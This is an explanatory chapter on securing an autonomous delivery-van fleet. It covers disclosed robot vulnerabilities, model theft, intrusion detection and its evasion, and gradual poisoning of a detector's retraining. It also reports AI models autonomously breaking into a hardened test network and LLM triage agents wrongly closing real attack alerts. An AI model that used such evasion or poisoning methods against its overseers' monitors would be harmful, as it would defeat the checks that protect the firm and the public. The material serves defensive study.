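An attacker who can log in to a van's computer does not need stickers, lasers or cleverly worded delivery notes. Every van accepts remote connections from maintenance staff and installs the software that its update server sends. According to ITPro's *‘AI is accelerating a cybersecurity problem many organizations already had’*, the NCSC's report for the year to August 2026 attributed the start of 88% of incidents at large organisations to four conventional methods: exploiting a public-facing application, exploiting a remote-access service, misusing a valid account and phishing. The figure covers large organisations in general, but the delivery firm is exposed to all four methods.

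### The software around the model

In a robot, software called middleware carries messages between programs, for example from the camera to the planner and from the planner to the motors. The best-known middleware is the Robot Operating System (ROS), whose first version lets any program that can reach the network read messages and send its own. Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) cite research that found ROS robots open to the internet, often without any login, so a stranger could watch the sensors or send control messages. Cars have a similar weakness. Hamad and colleagues explain that the CAN bus, which links a car's control units, does not authenticate messages. An attacker who gets into one unit, perhaps over Bluetooth, can therefore pose as the engine controller.

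The server that collects the vans' recordings has to open files from outside. If the program that reads them mishandles a malformed file, whoever made the file may gain control of the server. Model files can be more dangerous. Python's pickle format, which developers have long used to store models, can hold instructions as well as numbers, and loading the file runs them. An engineer who loads a downloaded model just to try it may therefore run a stranger's program. Formats that store only numbers, such as safetensors, remove this danger, although the numbers can still contain a backdoor.

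Attackers can also compromise a system through suppliers' packages. Gong and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers altered an installation package for the security tools of ROS 2, the middleware's second version. The altered package sent the robot's credentials to the attacker, who could then send false control or sensor messages that passed authentication.

### Flaws in robots on sale

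Researchers have found many such flaws in commercial robots. *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (Laflamme, 2026) describes two in the Go2, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree. One, in firmware 1.1.7, let an attacker run programs with full control without logging in. An attacker could exploit the other, in version 1.1.11, by altering the preprogrammed actions stored in the phone app.

He then examined the G1 EDU, a humanoid robot from the same company. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) describes how an attacker could combine several modest errors to take over the robot via Bluetooth. The robot accepted the first setup messages from anyone nearby. Later steps required a secret key, but Unitree's cloud service gave a robot's key to any customer who asked, without checking who owned the robot. With the key, an attacker could reach faulty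 Wi-Fi setup code and take over the computer that controls the robot's movement.

Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) covers this case and two others:

| Product | What an attacker could do | State of the fix |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unitree G1 EDU | Take full control from Bluetooth range, and possibly spread from robot to robot | Unitree added the ownership check in July 2026. New firmware on 1 September reportedly blocks the attack, but Laflamme has not tested it |
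| Shark robot vacuums | Use one vacuum's certificate to command other people's, including the camera on some models | SharkNinja fixed it in its cloud service in July 2026 |
| Ghost Robotics Vision 60, a robot dog that armed forces use | Steer it and watch its cameras without a login, from its own Wi-Fi network | None reported |

Laflamme tested the spread between robots on only two machines in one room, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the Shark flaw. The cloud fixes took effect without any owner installing anything. A central server lets a maker repair every robot at once, but it also gives an attacker a way to reach them all.

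Several makers gave every unit the same secret. *Beyond Model Jailbreak* (2025) reports that all Go2 robots and their phone apps contained the same encryption key, so an attacker who extracted it once could hijack the setup of any of them. *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (2025) found that every unit of a Unitree humanoid had the same login credentials. Hypershell, which makes powered exoskeletons, left the administrator passwords for its database servers readable in its application's files, according to *Cybersecurity AI* (2026). These mistakes are avoidable. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* (2026), which compares six robot platforms, describes Boston Dynamics' Spot as a security benchmark and attributes the differences in security between platforms partly to cost targets and how makers deliver updates.

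In December 2026, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference opened a database of publicly disclosed flaws in robots, drones and their AI software. Modern Robotics & A.I. reports that attackers could exploit 897 of the 1,134 flaws the group assessed (79%) over a network or from nearby, and that only 8 required touching the hardware. Of the 255 flaws specific to robots, only half had a confirmed fix, compared with 90% of those in AI software. The database counts flaws that researchers have looked for and published, so it does not measure how often criminals use them.

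### One server and 1,000 vans

Suppose a hijacked van costs the delivery firm $20,000 on average. Somebody who tampers with one parked van causes a loss of $20,000, while somebody who sends a malicious update from the server to all 1,000 causes a loss of $20 million. If the first has a 10% chance of happening in a given year and the second only 1%, the expected annual losses are

$$0.10 \times \$20{,}000 = \$2{,}000 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.01 \times 1{,}000 \times \$20{,}000 = \$200{,}000.$$

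The server breach is a tenth as likely but costs 100 times as much on average. If spending $50,000 a year on protecting the server halves the chance of a breach, the firm pays $50 per van and cuts its expected losses by $100,000.

Even this calculation probably understates the difference, because losses grow faster than the number of vans. A thousand vans braking at once could block streets that ambulances need and leave the firm with no spare vehicles. Attackers also have far more reason to spend months on a server than on one van. The Shark case gives an idea of the scale. The researcher watched one cloud region for 24 hours and saw about 674,000 vacuums send the kind of reply associated with the command feature. He did not try to control them.

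### What the surveys count

Research on robots built on foundation models (large general-purpose models such as language models) concentrates on other attacks. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) classifies 58 attacks and 61 defences from papers up to August 2026. Of the attacks, 29 involve perception and sensors, while 6 involve middleware, networks and outside services. Only 2 defences cover those services, compared with 46 that cover the commands a model issues.

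Liu and colleagues warn that these counts measure researchers' attention and are a poor guide to danger. The counts also make conventional flaws look rarer than they are, because the team collected work on foundation models and included only five attacks from general system security. The public database has the opposite bias, because it rarely lists a model's tendency to obey a misleading sign as a software flaw.

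The quality of the evidence is a better guide to priorities than the counts. Researchers used flaws in Unitree and Shark products to take control of machines that anyone could buy. Many attacks on models have worked only on research systems or in simulation, and Gong and colleagues note that tests of manipulated instructions remain limited to particular tasks and platforms. A firm with a small budget should therefore secure logins, update channels and exposed services first.

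Foundation models can make a conventional flaw worse. Liu and colleagues point out that a false message in the middleware might once have affected a single control program, whereas a language model may now treat it as evidence and base a whole plan on it. In an experiment that Gong and colleagues describe, an attacker intercepted the connection between a robot vacuum and the cloud-based language model directing it. The attacker could delete reports of obstacles and replace safe commands with unsafe ones. Authenticating the connection would have helped, but making the model more robust would not.

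Ma, Guo and colleagues argue in *What Breaks Embodied AI Security* (2026) that many failures come from neither software flaws nor weaknesses in the AI model. Each of a robot's actions may be safe on its own, yet a series of them can end in a collision, and the same movement can be harmless in one position and dangerous in another. If they are right, a firm that fixed every software flaw and bought a better model would still need to check what its autonomous vans physically do.

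### Stealing a model

A trained model is a file, and anyone who can read the file can copy it. A model with one billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick. The firm has to protect the copy on its server, the copies its engineers work with and the copy in each of 1,000 vans that stand unattended in the street. Encrypting the file helps while the van is off, but the van's computer has to decrypt the parameters to drive, so the firm also needs hardware that stops other programs from reading them.

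An attacker can also copy a model without ever seeing the file, by sending it inputs and recording the answers. Some simple models give themselves away completely. Suppose a fraud detector takes $d$ numbers about an order and returns the probability

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x + b)}}, \qquad\text{so that}\qquad \ln\frac{p}{1-p} = w\cdot x + b.$$

Each answer is one linear equation in the unknown weights $w$ and $b$. With 1,000 inputs there are 1,001 unknowns, so 1,001 well-chosen queries reveal the whole model if the service returns exact probabilities.

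Large neural networks do not yield to a few equations. The attacker instead trains a substitute $g_\phi$ to give the same answers as the firm's model $f_\theta$ on $m$ queries:

$$\min_\phi \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} L\big(g_\phi(x_j),\, f_\theta(x_j)\big).$$

An attacker can steal a firm's model by training a substitute in the ordinary way, but on labels that the firm's model supplies. The substitute usually only approximates the original, and the firm can slow the theft by limiting queries per account and returning labels without their probabilities.

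An attacker who copies the model file gains white-box access. They can compute exact gradients and test as many stickers or delivery notes as they like without the firm seeing any suspicious queries. A substitute model gives less certainty, because an attack designed on it still has to transfer to the real one. Gong and colleagues list 15 attacks that manipulate a model's instructions or what it sees, 4 of which require white-box access. A stolen copy makes those 4 possible and lets the attacker practise most of the others without limit. Retraining the van's model afterwards may not remove this advantage, because attacks often transfer between a model and its successor.

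### Faster and cheaper, but not new

Attackers have begun using AI to search for ordinary flaws. On 24 November 2026, the NCSC reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026) explains that attackers combined security-testing programs with cheap open models or illegally resold access to commercial ones. These programs try everything a target has on the internet in quick succession. In one case, an agent given only rudimentary instructions found and exploited a flaw at a healthcare organisation in Argentina within 90 minutes.

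NCSC officials wrote that attacks had become faster, cheaper and more persistent, but that none of the weaknesses or methods was new. They said good practice can prevent nearly everything the agency has seen. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools* lists the usual openings as weak programming interfaces, default or leaked credentials and configuration mistakes. Patching quickly would not fix a default password, so the firm also needs an inventory of what it exposes to the internet. The NCSC also recommends rate limits and decoy credentials that no honest user would touch. The agency's sample is biased, however, because automated attacks at this speed are noisy and a quiet intruder is less likely to appear in its records.

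A week later, the UK AI Security Institute reported a test suggesting that the November finding may not hold for long. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, although its designers had not planted a way in. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026), the models ran their own experiments, devised new techniques and built or repaired their own tools. GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The conditions favoured the models, because their safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a misconfigured router gave them a better starting position than the institute had intended. Basic precautions will still stop the cheap attacks of 2026, but attackers with models this strong may not need a weakness as basic as a default password.

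### Controls and what each one stops

Signed updates protect against the worst case, a breached update server. The firm's engineers sign each release with a private key kept on a separate, offline machine, and every van refuses software without a matching signature. The intruder can then withhold updates but cannot make the vans accept fake ones. The vans should also refuse any version older than their own, or the intruder could send them a genuine old release with a known flaw. *Cybersecurity AI* describes a robot without signed updates, from the window-cleaner maker HOBOT, that accepted arbitrary firmware from anyone who could connect to its update service. A signature shows only that the firm approved a release, so it gives no protection if the firm unknowingly includes a supplier's malicious package.

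A parts list records every package, its version and its supplier. For a model, it also records the file's fingerprint and the source of the training data. When someone discloses a flaw in a package, the firm can look up which vans contain it instead of searching 1,000 machines. Checking the fingerprint reveals whether someone swapped the file after the firm approved it, but not whether the model already had a backdoor when it arrived.

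Isolation limits the damage from files that the firm cannot trust. Engineers open recordings and downloaded models on a machine that stores no passwords or signing keys and has no route to the rest of the network. A malicious file may take over that machine, but it cannot steal anything valuable or reach other systems. The isolated machine should pass on only data in a fixed, simple format.

Credentials should differ between vans, expire quickly and permit only what one van needs. *Cybersecurity AI* found HOBOT login tokens that lasted 180 days. A thief could use a one-hour token for an hour at most, unless they still controlled the van that renews it. Quick expiry alone would not have solved the Shark problem, because a new certificate with the same broad permissions would still have let an attacker command other people's vacuums.

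With a staged rollout, the firm sends an update to a few vans first and watches them before continuing. If the first stage has 10 vans and the firm notices a malicious update there with probability $d$, the expected number of vans affected is

$$10d + 1{,}000\,(1-d).$$

At $d = 0.9$, this is 109 vans instead of 1,000. A patient attacker can make $d$ close to zero by writing an update that behaves well for a month. An attacker who controls the server could also skip the stages, so the vans should require a separate signed permission for each stage.

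Staging also delays repairs. After the simulated break-ins, the NCSC's Peter Haigh urged organisations to fix vulnerabilities within hours, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*. But rushing is risky too, and CyberScoop mentions recent outages that seem partly due to widespread patching of flaws found by AI. The firm could stage an urgent update over hours instead of days and switch off the vulnerable feature on vans still waiting for it, though legal duties to patch may leave the firm less choice.

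The last control assumes that everything else has failed. A simple safety controller is a separate braking system like the one that would have stopped the robot car despite the misleading sign. It is a short program without any learned parts, and it brakes if the nearest obstacle is closer than the stopping distance,

$$v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a},$$

where $v$ is the van's speed, $t$ the controller's reaction time and $a$ its braking deceleration. At 30 km/h, with a reaction time of 0.2 seconds and braking at 5 metres per second squared, this is about 8.6 metres. Engineers can test such a program far more thoroughly than a neural network. It uses the van's current speed and surroundings, which partly answers Ma, Guo and colleagues' point that the same action can be safe in one situation and dangerous in another.

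The controller protects people only if an attacker cannot reach it. It needs its own connection to the brakes, because on an unauthenticated CAN bus a compromised unit could send false commands that appear to come from the controller. It also should not accept remote updates. Lidar spoofing can defeat it too, unless it has a second kind of sensor. Liu and colleagues add that overly cautious monitors cause frequent false stops, so the firm would need staff who can move stopped vans out of the road.

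## Machine learning for detecting intrusions

The delivery firm can stop a malicious update after the first ten vans only if it notices something wrong with them. Stolen passwords and compromised packages also do more damage the longer the intruder stays hidden. An intrusion detection system is software that monitors networks or computers for signs of attack and raises alerts.

### From a connection to an alert

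If somebody uses a stolen maintenance account to copy street recordings from the firm's server to a computer abroad over an encrypted connection, the firm's routers cannot read the files. They can still write a flow record, a short summary of the connection listing the two addresses, the two port numbers (which usually indicate the kind of service), the protocol, the duration, and the packets and bytes sent each way. The record might show that 4 gigabytes left the server, but not what they contained. El Mahdaouy, Oualil and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Learning for Contextualized NetFlow-Based Network Intrusion Detection*, explain that detectors increasingly rely on such records because encryption, privacy rules and the volume of traffic make it impractical to inspect contents.

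A program turns each record into a list of numbers $x$, called features. Some come straight from the record, such as the duration. Others require a look at earlier records, such as how many connections the same machine opened in the last minute. A model turns the features into a score $f_\theta(x)$, and the system raises an alert if

$$f_\theta(x) \ge t.$$

The firm chooses the threshold $t$. A lower threshold catches more attacks but flags more harmless events, such as the nightly backup, which also sends several gigabytes to another computer.

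### What each kind of detector misses

The oldest detectors compare events with signatures, which are descriptions of known attacks, such as an address criminals have used or a sequence of bytes from an exploit. A match is usually good evidence, and the analyst then knows what to look for. But signatures miss any attack that nobody has described yet, and an attacker who rents a new address or changes a few bytes may get past them.

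A classifier learns from records that people have labelled as attacks or as harmless, just as a van's perception model learns from labelled pictures. It can recognise variants of the attacks in its training data but may miss attacks of a different kind. It also needs many labelled attacks. A firm rarely has enough from its own network, so it has to use someone else's data.

An anomaly detector needs no examples of attacks. One common design is an autoencoder, a model that compresses each record and then rebuilds it. The developer trains it on normal traffic only, so it rebuilds familiar records well and strange ones badly. If $g(x)$ is the rebuilt record, the score is the error

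$$\lVert x - g(x) \rVert^2.$$

A model that flags unusual activity can catch attacks that nobody has seen before. It misses an intruder who behaves like the staff, for instance by using a stolen password during office hours to read files that the account's owner often reads. It also flags harmless changes, such as activity at a new depot in its first week.

Sommer and Paxson argued in 2010 that machine learning is good at finding more examples of what was in its training data, whereas an anomaly detector has to find things that were not in it. Treating everything unfamiliar as hostile makes sense only in a closed world, where the training data contain every kind of normal behaviour, and no busy network is like that. El Mahdaouy and colleagues also credit them with identifying a "semantic gap" between what a detector can measure and what counts as malicious. For example, a model can establish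 that an upload is unusual but not that it is theft.

Many detectors also miss some attacks because they judge each connection separately. An infected server might contact its controller every ten minutes for instructions. Each contact is small and looks ordinary, but 144 evenly spaced contacts a day are unusual. Detectors can find such patterns if their input covers a sequence of connections or a map of which machines communicate with each other, though they must then keep recent history for every machine in memory. El Mahdaouy and colleagues conclude that this context helps when an attack leaves traces in the timing of connections or the relationships between machines, but that how much it helps depends heavily on how rigorously researchers test it.

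### Twenty attacks among a million events

Say the firm's servers and vans report 1,000,000 events a day, such as logins, file transfers and connections, and 20 of them are malicious. The detector catches 99% of malicious events. Its false-positive rate, the share of harmless events that it wrongly flags, is 0.1%. Each day it raises

$$20 \times 0.99 = 19.8 \text{ true alerts} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 999{,}980 \times 0.001 \approx 1{,}000 \text{ false ones.}$$

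Its precision, the share of alerts that are real attacks, is therefore 19.8 / 1,019.8, or about 2%. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of events that are malicious, $D$ the share of attacks detected and $F$ the false-positive rate,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\pi D}{\pi D + (1-\pi)F}.$$

Since $\pi$ is only 0.00002 here, false alerts far outnumber true ones. Detecting every attack would raise precision only from 1.94% to 1.96%. For half of the alerts to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.002%, a fiftieth of its present value. Axelsson applied this argument to intrusion detection in 2000. He used the term "base-rate fallacy" for the mistake of forgetting how rare attacks are, which people tend to make when they hear "99% detection".

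If an analyst spends ten minutes on each alert, 1,020 alerts take 170 hours, a day's work for about 21 people. *ConCap* (Verkerken, D'hooge and colleagues, 2025) cites research that found security teams overwhelmed with false alarms. Accuracy, the share of events that a detector classifies correctly, does not reflect this problem. This detector is 99.9% accurate, but a program that never raised an alert would be 99.998% accurate.

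The firm could raise the threshold. Suppose this cuts the false-positive rate to 0.002% but also cuts detection to 50%. There are then about 10 true alerts and 20 false ones a day, which one person can check in five hours. The firm may still catch most intrusions while missing half of the malicious events, because an intrusion usually takes several steps. If the 20 events belong to two intrusions of ten steps each, and the detector's chances at each step are independent, it misses a whole intrusion with probability $0.5^{10}$, or about 0.1%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, since whatever hides one step may hide the others. Even so, the firm is probably better off with the higher threshold, because someone will read the 30 alerts, whereas 1,020 would go unread.

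A second detector could also check the alerts from the first. If it keeps 95% of the true alerts and 1% of the false ones, about 19 true and 10 false alerts remain. This works only if the two detectors use different evidence. If both look at the volume of data sent, both will flag the nightly backup.

### Why benchmark scores are too high

Researchers regularly report scores above 99% for new detectors, often on poor data. The best test would use traffic from the network that the detector is meant to protect, but companies are reluctant to share such recordings or to let researchers attack their machines. Most studies therefore use public datasets, many of them from small test networks. Verkerken and colleagues describe how, in 2021, other researchers found serious errors in the labels of CICIDS17, one of the most popular datasets, and a corrected version followed in 2022. Citations of the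 paper that introduced the dataset still rose from 1,600 in the third quarter of 2022 to 4,200 by the end of 2024, though some of the newer papers may have used the corrected version. El Mahdaouy and colleagues cite an analysis of seven popular datasets that found six recurring flaws, including too little variety and ambiguous labels.

Even with good data, a model's test score will be too high if information from the test data leaks into training. Suppose an attacker scans the firm's network and produces 5,000 almost identical records within a minute. If a researcher shuffles all the records and uses 70% for training, most of the scan goes into the training data and the rest into the test data, so the model can do well on the test by memorising the scan. Training on Monday to Thursday and testing on Friday prevents this. Researchers also usually rescale each feature to a standard range, and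 if they calculate that range from the whole dataset, some information about later attacks leaks into the training data.

Some high scores are mistakes. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (Koltai, Ács and Gazdag, 2026) found that a widely cited paper on car networks appeared to have swapped its count of correctly flagged attacks with its count of correctly ignored messages, which inflated its results. The cited paper's authors confirmed the inconsistency.

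### The same detector on another network

*Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (Hossain, Khan and colleagues, May 2026) tested how well detectors transfer between networks, using two public datasets, UNSW-NB15 (about 258,000 records) and TON_IoT (about 190,000). The best model was a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees. It classified 95.08% of held-out records correctly on UNSW-NB15 and 99.79% on TON_IoT. When it was trained on UNSW-NB15 and tested on TON_IoT, its accuracy fell to 38.07%, and in the opposite direction it was 39.54%. Tossing a coin would have given 50%, so the patterns the forest had learned on one network gave worse results than chance on the other.

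Logistic regression, a simpler model, was 77.79% accurate when moved from UNSW-NB15 to TON_IoT. But its precision and detection figures imply that about 78% of the TON_IoT records were attacks and that the model reached this accuracy by flagging almost everything.

Hossain and colleagues concede that part of the drop may be due to the features used rather than the change of network. The two datasets have only seven features in common, so the cross-network tests used those seven, while the tests within one dataset used all the features available.

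A study from July 2026 largely avoids the problem by using the same 16 features throughout. Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026), in *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, trained four small models on Edge-IIoTset, a dataset from an industrial test network, and tested them on two other datasets without retraining. They measured success with the F1 score, which is high only if precision and the share of attacks detected are both high:

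$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{share detected}}{\text{precision} + \text{share detected}}.$$

The table gives the range across the four models, with attacks as rare in the two new datasets as in the original recordings.

| Test data | Records that are attacks | Precision | Attacks detected | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Edge-IIoTset (same network as training) | About 50% | 99% | 95% | 97% |
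| Gotham 2025 | 10.6% | 11% to 18% | 46% to 61% | 18% to 28% |
| WUSTL-IIoT-2021 | 7.3% | 5% to 7% | 67% to 98% | 9% to 13% |

Attacks made up 7.3% of the WUSTL records, and an alert from any of these models was no better at identifying one than picking a record at random. The decision tree detected 98% of the attacks only because it also flagged about 99% of the harmless records.

The same models reached F1 scores of 39% to 53% on another sample of the WUSTL data. Hakim and colleagues call this sample balanced, although their figures imply that about 37% of its records were attacks. The models detected the same share of attacks in both samples. The only difference was that attacks were rarer in this one, which lowered precision and therefore the F1 score, as in the fleet calculation.

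The failure fairly clearly came from a shortcut in the data. Earlier researchers had found that a classifier could do well on a popular dataset using the destination port alone, because the port was linked to how the attacks had been staged. Hakim and colleagues tried to rule this out by replacing port numbers with four broad categories, but the decision tree then relied most on another shortcut, whether a record had no destination port at all. That was true of 40.5% of the attack records in Edge-IIoTset, but only 0.42% in Gotham and 0.09% in WUSTL. The Gotham result is the fairer test, because the WUSTL data also lacked four of the 16 features, which Hakim and colleagues filled with zeros.

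The delivery firm should therefore test any detector on its own traffic before paying for it. ConCap, which Verkerken and colleagues built, makes this easier by running attacks between simulated machines in an isolated environment. Everything the attacking machine sends is malicious, so its traffic can be labelled correctly and automatically. The firm can mix the recorded attacks with recordings of its own normal traffic and count the false alarms, but the test covers only the attacks that were simulated.

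### Traffic that has to keep working

An attacker who alters a picture can choose almost any pixels, but an attacker who alters network traffic has to keep the attack working. If $W$ is the set of feature lists that a working version of the attack can produce, the attacker looks for

$$\min_{x \in W} f_\theta(x).$$

How much a detector restricts attackers depends on the features it uses. Attackers can easily add junk data to a connection or pause between packets, but a thief who wants 10 gigabytes of recordings has to move 10 gigabytes, less whatever compression saves. If the detector flags any connection that sends more than 500 megabytes, the thief can use 25 connections of 400 megabytes. If it instead flags any machine that sends more than 100 megabytes a day to an unfamiliar address, the thief needs 100 days, or many machines and addresses. The second rule can still be evaded, but a thief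 who takes 100 days gives the firm more time to notice other signs of the theft.

Many experiments on evasion ignore the restriction that an altered record must describe a connection a real machine could make. Hakim and colleagues altered 100 records using an attack that needs to see only the model's decisions. Accuracy fell from about 95% to 6% for two of their models and to about 50% for the other two. But the attack changed the 16 numbers in each record directly, so some of the altered records may not describe a possible connection. The experiment therefore shows that the models are fragile, but not how easily a working attack would get past them.

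### Retraining, and who else can influence it

Normal traffic changes as the firm updates its software, hires people and reorganises its network, so a detector becomes less accurate over time. Researchers call this drift. It can also happen overnight, for example when an update makes 1,000 vans contact a new server. The firm then has to retrain the detector on recent records, which somebody has to label. El Mahdaouy and colleagues describe systems that reduce this work by asking analysts to label only some records, typically those the model is least certain about. Other systems store old examples and mix them into each round of retraining so that the model can still detect older attacks.

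Retraining helps some models more than others. Hakim and colleagues updated their four models with up to 14,805 labelled records from the Gotham network. The decision tree's F1 score rose from 17% to 64%, but only with the full amount. A recurrent neural network reached 59% with 2,961 records, then fell to 43% with 14,805. A third model gained very little, and the fourth did not improve. The tree had an advantage because the researchers retrained it on both its original data and the new records, but updated the neural networks on the new records alone.

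Retraining also lets an attacker influence the detector, which is a form of data poisoning. An anomaly detector learns from recent traffic that the firm presumes to be harmless, and an intruder who is already inside produces some of that traffic. Suppose the detector accepts daily uploads of up to 10% more than the highest in the previous week, and the firm retrains it every week. An intruder who raises the uploads by 10% a week never triggers an alert. After $n$ weeks the accepted level has grown by a factor of

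$$1.1^n,$$

which is more than double after 8 weeks and more than tenfold after 25.

To catch an intruder who gradually pushes up the accepted level of uploads, the firm can set an alert for whenever that level exceeds 1.5 times what it was a year earlier. The intruder would trigger this alert in the fifth week. Growth of that size in the firm's business would trigger it too, so the limit should apply to uploads per van. The firm can also wait a few weeks before training on new traffic, and leave out any machine on which it has found an intruder in the meantime. Classifiers are vulnerable through the analysts who label their alerts. An attacker who repeatedly sets off the same harmless alert may eventually get the analysts to mark everything similar as safe.

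### Detection inside a van

Each message on the CAN bus, the unauthenticated network connecting a van's control units, has an identifier and up to eight bytes of data. Koltai and colleagues distinguish three kinds of attack. In fabrication, the attacker adds forged messages to the genuine ones. In suspension, the attacker silences a control unit. In a masquerade, the attacker silences a unit and sends forged messages in its place.

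A detector can catch most fabrication attacks from message timing. If the speed message normally arrives every 10 milliseconds and an attacker sends a forged one after each genuine one, 200 arrive each second instead of 100. Suspension attacks should also leave a visible gap. A masquerade attack keeps the genuine message's identifier and timing, so a detector has to examine the contents or the electrical properties of the signal.

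False alarms are an even bigger problem here than on the firm's servers. *CarDS* (2026), a dataset from a modern electric car, contains 397,383,125 CAN messages recorded in just over nine hours, or about 12,000 a second. At that rate, a van driven eight hours a day would produce about 350 million messages daily. To raise only one false alarm a day, a detector that judges each message separately would need a false-positive rate of about 0.0000003%. Even then, a fleet of 1,000 vans would produce 1,000 false alarms a day.

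Koltai and colleagues tested five published detectors on seven datasets, training them only on normal traffic. Three of the detectors work on raw messages. One compares short sequences of message identifiers with those it recorded in normal traffic. Another learns which states of the vehicle usually occur together, and the third draws a boundary around normal traffic statistics. The table shows their F1 scores on five sets of recordings:

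| Detector | Opel Astra | Renault Clio | Volvo V40 (DAGA) | ROAD | CrySyS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Known sequences of identifiers | 30% | 23% | 99.9% | 63% | 90% |
| Associations between vehicle states | 30% | 89% | 95% | 68% | 97% |
| Boundary around normal traffic | 79% | 85% | 98% | 96% | 95% |

The Opel and the Renault faced identical attacks, so the association method's jump from 30% to 89% must come from differences in the cars' normal traffic. The ranking of the detectors also changes from car to car, and a manufacturer that tested only on the Volvo would have chosen the detector that did worst on the Renault.

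Some of these scores overstate how well the detectors work. The boundary method scored 98% on the Volvo, but its balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of attacks and of normal traffic classified correctly, was only 57%, where guessing would give 50%. Koltai and colleagues divided recordings into one-second windows and counted a window as an attack if it contained any malicious message. In the Volvo data nearly every window did, so a detector could get a high F1 score by flagging everything. For detectors that produce scores, they also chose the threshold that gave the best F1 on each dataset, which a manufacturer could not do in advance. Subtle attacks were hard for all three detectors. The best F1 score was 94% for floods of messages, but 51% for replayed messages and 14% for suspension.

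In *On the Real-World Applicability of Automotive CAN Intrusion Detection Systems*, Lazeski, Zohner and colleagues (2026) trained decision trees on commonly used datasets because people can read the rules a tree learns. They found that many datasets contain only simple attacks that are easy to tell apart from normal traffic, and that the trees had learned accidental features of the recordings. Their analysis covers only detectors that judge one message at a time. They argue for detection that starts from the vehicle's specifications and uses machine learning as an additional tool.

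Fixed rules suit a vehicle's network better than an office network because the vehicle's engineers decide in advance which messages exist, how long they are and how often they appear. *Towards Practical Automotive Intrusion Detection Systems* (2026) proposes two such rules. One compares the length of each message with the lengths seen in attack-free traffic. The other identifies whether a field normally holds a constant, a counter, one of a few values or a sensor reading, and raises an alert if a constant changes or a counter jumps. The paper's abstract reports greater accuracy and fewer false positives than conventional methods.

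Simple methods can outscore complex ones on the same car. On the CrySyS recordings, the list of known sequences scored 90%, while two deep neural networks scored 31% and 27%. The comparison is not quite fair, because the neural networks had to detect attacks that altered message contents, which a list of identifiers cannot detect. A rule works well when an attack changes something that the manufacturer fixed. It fails when forged messages have the right length and timing and contain a plausible speed. Detecting those messages requires either a learned model or a physical check, such as comparing the reported speed with the van's motion sensors. Most learned detectors for the CAN bus use both the contents and the timing of messages, according to *Deep Defence on Wheels* (2026).

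Learned detectors that look only at message contents are easy to evade, at least on paper. In *Evaluating False Alarm and Missing Attacks in CAN IDS*, Hossain and Moriano (2026) allowed an attacker to change each data byte by at most 5 on its scale of 0 to 255, but not the identifier or length. They calculated the changes on a neural network and then tried them on other models. In an attack that forces the reversing lights on, a random forest missed 1.7% of the original malicious messages and 93% of the altered ones. Extra trees, a related method, did better, but its misses still rose from 1.8% to 50%. Hossain and Moriano do not claim that the altered messages still have their physical effect. A light may depend on a single bit, so changing the byte may switch it off again. The rate of false alarms changed little, but it was already too high. Without any attack, the neural network wrongly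 flagged 384 of 450,554 harmless messages, which would mean about ten false alarms a second at the message rate in *CarDS*.

The firm has to decide in advance which alerts trigger an action, because a van cannot wait for an analyst to review them. When messages break a rule that normal traffic never breaks, the van could refuse remote commands and pull over. It could send weaker signs, including any score from a learned model, to the server, where the firm can check whether other vans report the same thing. An intruder could then halt a van by deliberately breaking a rule, but somebody who can send messages on the bus can already halt it by flooding the bus.

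## Language models that investigate alerts and find flaws

The delivery firm's detector raises 1,020 alerts a day, of which only about 20 are real, and checking them all would take about 21 analysts. A language-model agent could do part of this triage, deciding which alerts to investigate and which to close. A similar agent could look for flaws in the firm's own code before an attacker finds them.

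### One alert from start to finish

Suppose the detector flags a maintenance account that sent 4 gigabytes to an unfamiliar address at 2 a.m. The program around the model passes it the alert as text, with the time, the machine, the account and the detection rule that fired, along with a list of searches it may run on the firm's logs. The model might start with the account's other logins that night. If one came from a country where the firm has no staff, it might check whether any of the firm's machines had contacted the address before. A nightly backup, for instance, would go to the same address every night. After each result, the model either searches again or uses what it has found to decide whether to escalate the alert to a human analyst or close it, and gives a written reason.

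Wrongly escalating an alert wastes perhaps ten minutes of an analyst's time, but wrongly closing one may let the intruder carry on, because nobody looks at the alert again.

Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026), in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, measured how often agents make these mistakes. (A SOC, or security operations centre, is the team that handles alerts.) Their test, ALERT-BENCH, replays four days of recorded logs containing an attack. They drew 1,247 alerts from it, 225 of them caused by the attack. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, investigated every alert in five ways. The simplest was to run up to three searches and answer. The others were to search step by step, to run three investigations and take a vote, to review its own answer, and to write and answer checking questions before deciding.

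The simplest method worked best, but it still closed 40.4% of the attack alerts. The agent with the checking questions closed 70.2% and used more than six times as much text per alert.

### Why the agents closed real attacks

The agents often missed attacks when their searches returned nothing. The agent that searched step by step closed 98.6% of attack alerts when none of its searches returned a record, and 30.3% when at least one did. The agents tended to treat an empty result as a sign that nothing was wrong, though it may only mean that they looked at the wrong hour or machine. Across all five methods, no records were retrieved in 211 of the 602 missed attacks.

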